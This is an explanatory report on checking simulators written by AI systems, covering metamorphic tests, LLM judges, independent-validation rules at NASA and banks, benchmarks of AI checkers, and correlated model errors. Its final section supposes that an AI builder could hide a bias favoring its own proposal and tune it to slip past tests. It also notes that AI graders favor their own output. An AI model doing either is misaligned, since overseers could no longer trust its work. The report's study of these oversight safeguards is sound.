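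One question was when a particular loan application would finish if 30% of cases took one route at a decision point and 70% took the other. All six loan simulators that the Claude models had written on OTF-Tools passed the history check, and all six gave the recorded time of 47,253 seconds. The correct answer was 207,014 seconds, about 44 hours later. Comparing the six programs would not have revealed the error, because they all agreed. Vouch checked another application whose random number required it to switch routes under the new probabilities. None of the programs switched it, so Vouch declined all six answers.

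### Where Vouch helped less

Almost all of Vouch's advantage over the history check came from OTF-Tools, a platform the researchers had modified because the original often failed on their documents. The coding agent's programs gave nearly 1,800 answers without an error, so Vouch could not improve them. Almost 70% of the answers were wrong in programs written by open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run, and Vouch released answers for only 4.2% of the pairs.

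The choice of tests also mattered. When the researchers replaced Vouch's tests with general ones not aimed at the requested change, 205 wrong answers remained, almost as many as after the history check alone. Vouch caught the routing errors because somebody had written a test for routing. It might do much worse on a kind of mistake its developers had not thought of.

Vouch also declined 430 of the 6,075 correct answers, or 7.1%. Most of these came from programs that had failed the history check. Vouch declined another 71 because of its record of failures. Once a program had failed a test of removing a particular machine, Vouch declined every later question about removing that machine. Repeating the tests for every question would have recovered those 71 answers and caught the same errors, but would have taken about 25% more program runs.

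Vouch released no answers after a change in the rules. The researchers added one worker to a group and supplied new records and questions to match, and every program failed the history check on the new records. A hospital that had just hired another surgeon would likewise get no answers from Vouch until somebody rebuilt or repaired its simulator. Withholding the answers was partly justified, because 47% of the programs' answers were wrong. But another method, which accepted an answer only if Claude Haiku reached the same one by reading the rules and records directly, released answers to 47% of the questions with no errors.

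### Language models as judges

Abdul-Muumin and colleagues also had language models judge which answers to trust. One judge read the rules, the records, the program and the answer. A second judged the program once for each recorded period, without seeing the question. A third could run the program before deciding. Any judge can avoid errors by declining more often, so the researchers compared the answers each judge was most confident in with an equal number of answers released by Vouch.

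Judges based on Claude Haiku accepted more wrong answers than Vouch did. Among 2,028 answers, the judge that read everything accepted 20 wrong ones and Vouch accepted 3. Among 6,352 answers, the judge that saw only the program and records accepted 196 wrong ones and Vouch accepted 5. The judge that could run the program accepted 8 wrong answers out of 679, while Vouch accepted none. That judge ran the program for only 42% of the answers and decided the rest by reading. Jev, a commercial model that gives only the probability that an answer is right, accepted 42 wrong answers among the same 2,028.

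Stronger judges may match or beat Vouch. Claude Sonnet judged 101 answers and, like Vouch, accepted no wrong ones. It accepted 94% of the answers, while Vouch accepted 84%. But the sample contained at most four wrong answers, and accepting 95 answers without an error is compatible with a true error rate of about 3%, little better than the 4.4% with no added check. Three open-weight judges accepted between one and three wrong answers on the same sample, too few to show that they were worse than Vouch.

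Vouch needed about 1.5 extra program runs per question. All the rule-based checks together typically took about 4 seconds, compared with 29 seconds per answer for the Haiku judge that read everything.

### What made exact grading possible

The researchers could grade every answer because they had complete written rules for each process. They also had to control for chance. In many simulators, removing one applicant changes the random numbers that all later applicants receive, so a before-and-after comparison mixes the effect of the change with the effect of chance. For the loan and pharmacy processes, the researchers used a technique called common random numbers. They tied each random number to a particular case and step and printed it in the description, so removing one applicant didn't change anyone else's numbers. The manufacturing and computer processes involved no chance.

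The correct answers came from reference code, which the researchers checked. For the loan and pharmacy processes, a separately started Claude model wrote a second program from the rules alone. The two programs agreed on 18 cases worked out by hand, 566 other scenarios and all 240 test questions. But Claude models had also helped write the reference code and built many of the simulators under test. If they all misread a rule the same way, the scoring would count the mistake as correct. Other checks against the written rules make this less likely but can't rule it out.

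Hospitals and economies rarely offer any of this. A hospital's written rules leave out much of what its staff do, such as letting a frightened patient go first. Nobody can record all the chance events that determined whether a patient developed an infection. A finance ministry knows the tax law exactly but has no complete rules for how people respond to it.

Exact grading also tests only whether a program follows the written rules, which is verification. Vouch released about 5,650 answers from the Claude-built programs, and only five were wrong. A real bank could not conclude from this that a simulator of its own loan process would be as accurate, because its staff might not follow the rules the simulator was built on.

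A hospital could still use metamorphic tests, as long as the relation they check holds in the real hospital. For example, it might cancel the last operation of the day in the simulator and check that the morning stays the same. But if surgeons hear of the cancellation before they start, they may take more time over the earlier operations. In that case, a simulator that left the morning unchanged would pass the test even though it was wrong.

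## Who checks a simulator that an AI built

Tests like these work only if someone thinks of the right ones, and this is less likely when the AI system that built the simulator also writes the tests. Space agencies and banks faced the same problem with human builders long before AI, and their rules are a useful starting point.

### How NASA and banks separate the checker from the builder

NASA has a program of independent verification and validation (IV&V) for its software. NASA's *IV&V Overview* uses a three-part definition of independence from the engineering body IEEE. Technical independence means that the checkers use their own expertise to assess the software, separately from the developer. Managerial independence means that a separate organization runs the checking and decides what to test, how and when. Financial independence means that the money comes from outside the development organization,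 so a project that is running late can't cut the checking to save money. NASA funds the program centrally, although projects may also buy services directly. NASA's *SWE-141* requires IV&V for the agency's top category of projects, for some in the second category, and for any others that a senior official selects.

US banks use models to decide whom to lend to and how much capital to hold. For 15 years their main rulebook was the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7. It called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get them fixed. It said validators should generally be staff who had not built the model, did not use it, and had no stake in whether it passed. Developers could do some of the validation if an independent party reviewed their work.

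In April 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators, replaced the earlier guidance, SR 11-7. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the regulators also withdrew the handbook booklet on model risk. The new guidance keeps effective challenge and mentions conflicts of interest between the people who build models and those who validate them. But under the guidance, the quality of validation depends on the rigor of the review rather than on how the bank organizes its staff. Regulators won't criticize a bank merely for not following the guidance.

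The new guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents. On a plain reading, it would cover an ordinary statistical credit model that a language model wrote, but not the language model that wrote or validated it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. Its *Model Risk Management* (2026) said that regulators would soon ask banks about their use of AI.

In November the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) gave the agency's examiners a framework for judging how banks use AI, which the OCC now calls "super intelligence". The framework suggests more independent validation where a failure would do more harm. The OCC wrote it with the help of AI, and a human reviewed and approved the text. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework sets no new requirements and lets banks adjust how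 independent their checks are for each use.

| What is separate | NASA's definition | Bank guidance, 2011 | Bank guidance, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | A separate organization | Generally staff who neither build nor use the model | Experts independent enough to stay objective |
| Incentives | A separate budget | No stake in whether the model passes | Clear roles that take account of conflicts of interest |
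| Data | Not specified | Outcomes from a period not used in development | Real outcomes, with the approach left to the bank |
| Methods | Checkers choose their own | Can include comparison with alternative models | Can include comparison with other models |

These rules assume that the checkers are people, who differ in training and experience. A second copy of a language model probably overlooks the same kinds of errors as the copy that built the simulator, so separate data and methods matter more when AI does the checking. A copy that compares the simulator with new measurements could find errors that it would miss by rereading the code.

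### Can a language model tell when a flaw matters?

Every simulator simplifies something, so a checker that finds a flaw also has to judge whether the flaw changes the decision. *SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 13 language models make this judgment, using a simulator of the computer systems that run such models for many users.

The team treated the original simulator as the reference and made flawed copies by changing one computation in each. In one copy, each pair of chips has its own network link, although transfers share a connection in the written description of the system. For each problem, the language model had to choose the fastest of four candidate designs. It received the system description, the workload, and the flawed simulator's code and results.

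The problems came in 29 pairs. Both problems in a pair had the same designs, the same flaw and the same recommendation from the flawed simulator, but different workloads. According to the reference simulator, the recommendation was right for one workload and wrong for the other. For example, sharing a connection may not change which design is fastest when documents are short and transfers are small, but with long documents the transfers may delay each other enough to make another design better.

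Let U be a model's accuracy when the recommendation is right, and O its accuracy when the recommendation is wrong. The team calculated

judgment = (U + O)/2

disposition = (U − O)/2

A checker that accepts every recommendation scores 100% on U and 0% on O, so its judgment is 50 and its disposition is +50. A negative disposition means the checker does better on wrong recommendations than on right ones. The table shows five of the models. Each made 87 attempts, three on every pair.

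| Checker | U | O | Judgment | Disposition | Both problems solved, of 87 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92% | 99% | 95 | −3 | 79 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79% | 93% | 86 | −7 | 65 |
| Grok 4.7 | 77% | 56% | 67 | +10 | 37 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 94% | 37% | 66 | +29 | 32 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 99% | 0% | 49 | +49 | 0 |
| Accepting every recommendation | 100% | 0% | 50 | +50 | 0 |

The two best models did well, but the other 11 each solved fewer than half of the pairs. When given the correct simulator instead, 12 of the 13 models scored at least 97 on judgment. A hospital that tested an AI checker only on sound simulators would therefore learn almost nothing about how it handles flawed ones.

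Of the 1,238 responses that identified the flaw, 319, or about a quarter, still chose the wrong design. In 190 of these, the model kept a bad recommendation, in 102 it abandoned a good one, and in 27 it replaced a bad recommendation with another wrong design. The two best models made 29 errors after identifying the flaw, and in 25 of them they were too suspicious and abandoned a good recommendation. For the eight models where the effect on delay was measured, abandoning a good recommendation typically increased the 95th-percentile request delay by 14%.

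Telling models to check the simulator more carefully had mixed effects. When the team asked GPT-5.6 Sol to read the simulator's code and compare it with the description, it identified the flaw in 166 of 174 responses, up from 112 without that instruction. It also solved 25 more of the problems with a wrong recommendation, but 16 fewer of those with a right one. GPT-5.6 Luna solved five more of the former and eight fewer of the latter. The instruction implies that something is wrong, which may have made the models more suspicious.

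A more specific instruction worked better. In a smaller test, the team asked models to consider whether the flaw affected all the designs equally before deciding, and they solved 74 of 120 pairs, up from 61. This fits the earlier point that an error common to all the options cancels out in a comparison. A hospital could give a human reviewer the same instruction.

SIRIS covers one kind of system and seven planted flaws, all of which a careful reader could find by comparing the code with a correct description. A checker of a hospital simulator has no correct description of how patients deteriorate to compare the code with. The right answers in SIRIS also come from a simulator. SIRIS includes one comparison on real machines, in which the design that started responding fastest was the one both versions of the simulator had recommended. This is encouraging evidence for the simulator, but the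 comparison didn't test whether a language model can improve a real system by rejecting bad advice.

### Rerunning the simulator with other assumptions

A checker can also run the simulator instead of only reading it. Yang, Li and Rodríguez (2026), in *Simulate, Reason, Decide*, describe MechSim, a group of language-model agents that try to explain why a simulator gives the result it does. The agents list the simulator's assumptions and draw a graph of how its variables affect each other. They then change one parameter or assumption, φ, from φ₁ to φ₂, rerun the simulator and see how the outcome y changes:

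sensitivity = (average y when φ = φ₂) − (average y when φ = φ₁)

Another agent checks each explanation against the graph, the scientific literature and, where possible, the reruns. In the school-closure example, reruns would show that closing schools ends the outbreak if schools account for 40% of transmission, but not if they account for 20%. A health ministry would learn that its decision depends on schools' share of transmission, but it would not learn the actual share.

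The team tested MechSim on COVID-19, measles and supply chains, with six to nine policies to rank in each experiment. They used a more detailed simulator, called the oracle, to determine which policies were best. The table shows what share of each method's top three recommendations were among those policies when every method used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Subject | MechSim | Best of three other methods |
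|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 82% | 71% |
| Supply chains | 90% | 82% |
| Measles | 61% | 72% |

Across three language models and four measures of ranking, MechSim was best in 31 of 36 comparisons. The paper's other measures suggest that the oracle often preferred about five of the six to nine policies, so choosing at random would score between 56% and 83%, which makes MechSim's scores less impressive. MechSim also had the results of its reruns and the literature search, so its advantage may come from more information rather than better reasoning.

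The oracle that supplied the correct answers was again a simulator. If it and the simulators under test all assume that people obey a lockdown as well in its tenth week as in its first, a government could learn nothing from a perfect score about what happens when people tire of the rules. In a separate task, MechSim had to pick the simulator that would forecast best, and the team scored its COVID-19 choices against real deaths. Its first choice had the lowest excess error in eight of nine comparisons across the three subjects. That is useful evidence about forecasting, but nobody changed a policy to see whether the predicted effect followed.

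### Checkers that make the same mistakes

One way to guard against an unreliable checker is to use several. Since 1978, engineers have proposed having separate teams write the same program and choosing the output by a vote among the versions. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions again because language models have made programs cheap to write. The method depends on the versions failing independently. If each fails on one input in a thousand, two independent versions will both fail on one in a million.

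Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions from the same specification (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*). Each version was extremely reliable, but two or more failed on the same test substantially more often than independence would predict. A likely reason is that some parts of a problem are hard for everybody. Supporters of multiversion programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had described it inaccurately.

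Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot establish that programs fail independently when they have to be extremely reliable. Suppose two programs each fail once in a million inputs. If their failures are independent, they will fail together once in a trillion inputs. Showing with 95% confidence that joint failures are this rare would take about three trillion tests without one, or 95 years at a thousand tests a second.

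Language models also share errors, even when different companies make them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on several large sets of test results and found that they often gave the same wrong answer. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models tended to agree more in their errors, so using the two best models may not provide much independence.

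Having several models vote doesn't solve this problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote often chose a different one.

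*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.77 between three models on 568 forecasting questions, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typically reported for people. Some of this correlation comes from events nobody could have foreseen. If three forecasters each give an election upset a 20% chance and it happens, they all have the same error, even if 20% was the right figure. The models were also of the GPT-4o generation. None of these three studies tested models on simulators, but all six loan simulators in the previous section gave the same wrong answer, which suggests that the problem occurs with simulators too.

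A small calculation shows how much a shared tendency to err costs. Suppose each of two checkers misses a serious flaw with probability q, and the correlation between their misses is r. The chance that both miss it is

q² + r·q(1 − q)

With q = 0.1, a single checker approves 100 of every 1,000 seriously flawed simulators.

| Correlation between misses | Flawed simulators that both checkers approve | Flaws caught only because of the second checker |
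|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.2 | 28 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 45 |
| 0.77 | 79 | 21 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 |

Adding more checkers of the same kind may not help. A correlation of about 0.5 would arise if every copy of a model missed the same 5% of serious flaws and each copy also missed about 5% of the rest at random. Two copies would then both approve 53 of the 1,000 flawed simulators, and all ten of ten copies would still approve 50.

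A mediocre second checker whose weaknesses differ from the first checker's can be as useful as an excellent one whose weaknesses are similar. If the first checker misses 10% of serious flaws and an independent nurse or engineer misses half, the two together will miss 0.1 × 0.5, or 50 in 1,000. That is slightly better than the result with a second AI checker that misses only 10% but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first checker's.

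Language models that grade answers tend to score their own output higher than other output, so an AI checker may overrate a simulator that it wrote. A hospital could reduce this risk by hiding each simulator's author from the checker, though the checker might still give higher scores to code that resembles its own.

### Does every checker need a checker?

If an AI system validates the simulator, somebody has to validate that system, and so on. Ancient skeptics used the same kind of argument against knowledge in general. For simulators it has four premises:

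1. A simulator's result is a reason to act only if somebody has good grounds for trusting the simulator on that question.
2. Those grounds must come from a validator, which may be a person, a program or another AI system.
3. A validator's approval counts only if somebody has good grounds for trusting the validator.
4. Those grounds must come from a further validator.

It would follow that the chain of validators either never ends, goes round in a circle, or stops at one that nobody has checked.

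The first premise is hard to dispute, but the second is too narrow, because people can also judge an action by its results. Google's rule for allocating computing jobs, described in the first section, recovered computing resources on real machines whether or not the simulator was right.

The third premise is reasonable if trust can come in degrees. Suppose a simulator has a 20% chance of containing a serious flaw, and a checker catches 90% of such flaws and never raises a false alarm. After the checker approves the simulator, the chance of a flaw falls to 0.02/0.82, or about 2.4%. Approval by a second, equally accurate and independent checker reduces it to about 0.25%. Two steps may be enough for many decisions, so the chain of checkers doesn't have to go on forever. But if the checkers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second approval reduces the chance of a flaw only to about 1.4%.

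The fourth premise is false if a checker's record can justify trusting it. An engineer can plant 50 flaws in copies of a simulator and count how many the checker finds, as Hwang and colleagues did in a more elaborate way. The engineer already knows what the flaws are, so scoring the checker doesn't require another validator. The weakness of this test is that a checker that finds 45 of the flaws may still miss a kind of mistake the engineer didn't think to plant.

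The argument is therefore a strong objection to a chain made up entirely of similar AI systems, because they may all share the same blind spot. It doesn't show that validation is impossible, but the chain has to end in something whose reliability doesn't depend on the builder's assumptions. There are four main candidates, and each works only partly.

Measurements of the real system can check a simulator independently of what its builder believed. For example, a stopwatch can be used to time how long staff take to clean an operating room, and the stopwatch can be checked against another clock without relying on a theory of how hospitals work. The main limitation is that measurements cover only part of what the simulator predicts. Cleaning times don't show how often patients will cancel under a new rule, and nobody can measure the outcome of an action that nobody has taken. Whoever chooses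 the measurements can also avoid those that might expose the simulator's errors, so the AI system that built the simulator shouldn't choose them.

**Conservation laws.** The simulated motor that delivered more energy than it received was certainly wrong, and a short calculation showed this without relying on the agent that wrote the model. A hospital simulator can be checked in a similar way, since every patient who arrives must leave, die or still be there. But a simulator can obey all such rules and still be wrong. The two epidemic models that disagreed about closing schools both kept the population constant. If the builder also writes the check, it may repeat its own mistakes there, such as confusing hours with minutes.

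**Small reversible trials.** A hospital can try a new surgical schedule in one clinic for a month and go back to the old one if waits get longer. This tests the decision itself, so many errors in the simulator would not mislead anybody about that clinic. But the trial is likely to miss rare harms. If the new schedule kills one extra patient in 1,000, a trial with 500 patients has a 61% chance of including no such death. A trial in one clinic can also succeed because that clinic borrows nurses from the others, which can't happen once every clinic adopts the schedule. Some decisions, such as building a hospital, can't be tried on a small scale and then reversed.

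**Independently written code.** A second team can write its own simulator from the same description. If the two programs disagree, at least one contains a mistake that its team might not have noticed alone. Agreement is weaker evidence, as Knight and Leveson's experiment showed. Both programs will also share any error in the description, such as leaving out the extra hour of cleaning after an infectious patient. Having the second team observe the hospital and write its own description takes more work but removes this shared source of error.

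These checks work better together because they tend to miss different errors. A stopwatch can reveal the missing hour of cleaning even if two independent programs agree, and comparing two programs can reveal a coding error that affects only situations nobody has measured. Except for building the second simulator, each check also takes fairly little effort compared with the harm from a bad schedule.

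### When the builder favors its own proposal

The mistakes discussed so far could favor a proposed action or count against it. When the same system or company proposes the action and builds the simulator that tests it, the simulator's errors may consistently favor the proposal.

This can happen without any dishonesty. Suppose a builder has little evidence about four details of a waiting-list simulator: how often patients cancel, how fast they deteriorate, how long cleaning takes, and how to count people still waiting when the year ends. Each detail has two reasonable options, one that makes the new rule look half a week better and one that makes it look half a week worse. If the builder picks the favorable option every time, it can easily defend each choice on its own, but it will report that the rule saves two weeks even if the rule saves nothing.

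Debugging can introduce the same bias. When a simulation shows the proposal doing badly, the builder looks for a bug and often finds one, but stops looking when the proposal does well. The remaining bugs will then tend to favor the proposal, even though the builder never added one on purpose.

A reviewer can expose the first kind of bias by running all 16 combinations of the four choices. The rule's apparent advantage would range from −2 to +2 weeks and average zero. An AI system could do this quickly, and it resembles what MechSim's agents do when they change assumptions. The reviewer still has to know that the four choices existed, so the builder should keep a record of the options it rejected. The hospital can counter the bias from debugging by freezing the simulator and its tests before anybody proposes a schedule. After any later correction, it would have to rerun all the alternatives,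 including the old schedule.

A deliberate bias is harder to find because the builder can adapt it to the tests. An AI system might produce one without being told to cheat, if its training rewarded it for proposals that people approved. The code could contain a rule that shortens operations only under the proposed schedule. The simulator could still reproduce last year's records, because the hospital didn't use that schedule then. If the rule affected one schedule in 10,000, a test of 200 randomly chosen schedules would have about a 2% chance of including an affected one.

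The checker therefore has to test the proposal itself and keep some of the tests secret. One simple test is to rename the operating rooms or number the patients differently, which shouldn't change the average wait. Another is to move one routine operation by ten minutes. If the schedule's whole advantage disappears, somebody should find out why. Both tests could miss a subtle bias, such as code that slightly understates the length of every kind of operation the proposal favors. A simulator written by someone who has never seen the proposal would be better protection.

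Separation is hardest when an AI system keeps changing the simulator during its search. Hwang and colleagues cite a database project in which AI developed the simulator together with the policies it was testing. They recommend that anyone evaluating such a system record each version of the simulator and the policies, and keep a reference that doesn't change with the simulator. Otherwise, a rising score could mean either that the policies are improving or that the simulator is becoming easier to score well on.

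Using two AI systems doesn't remove the conflict of interest if one company sells both. A vendor that profits when a hospital adopts its schedules has a reason to supply a favorable simulator, even if separate teams built the two products. Under the 2026 bank guidance, validation by the bank or an outside party is still important even though vendors might withhold their code. A hospital could require in its contract that the vendor give an outside reviewer access. The reviewer's fee shouldn't depend on the result, which is the purpose of NASA's financial independence criterion.

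The hospital can also compare the simulator's forecasts with what happens after each change. Suppose the simulator has overestimated the benefit of the vendor's schedules by an average of three weeks, but the benefit of the hospital staff's schedules by only one. The simulator may be biased toward the vendor's schedules, but the optimizer's curse could produce the same gap if the vendor's system searched 5,000 schedules while the staff compared five. Choosing both sets of schedules from equally large searches would help separate the two explanations. Until then, the hospital should subtract about three weeks from the forecast benefit of the vendor's next schedule, whatever the cause.
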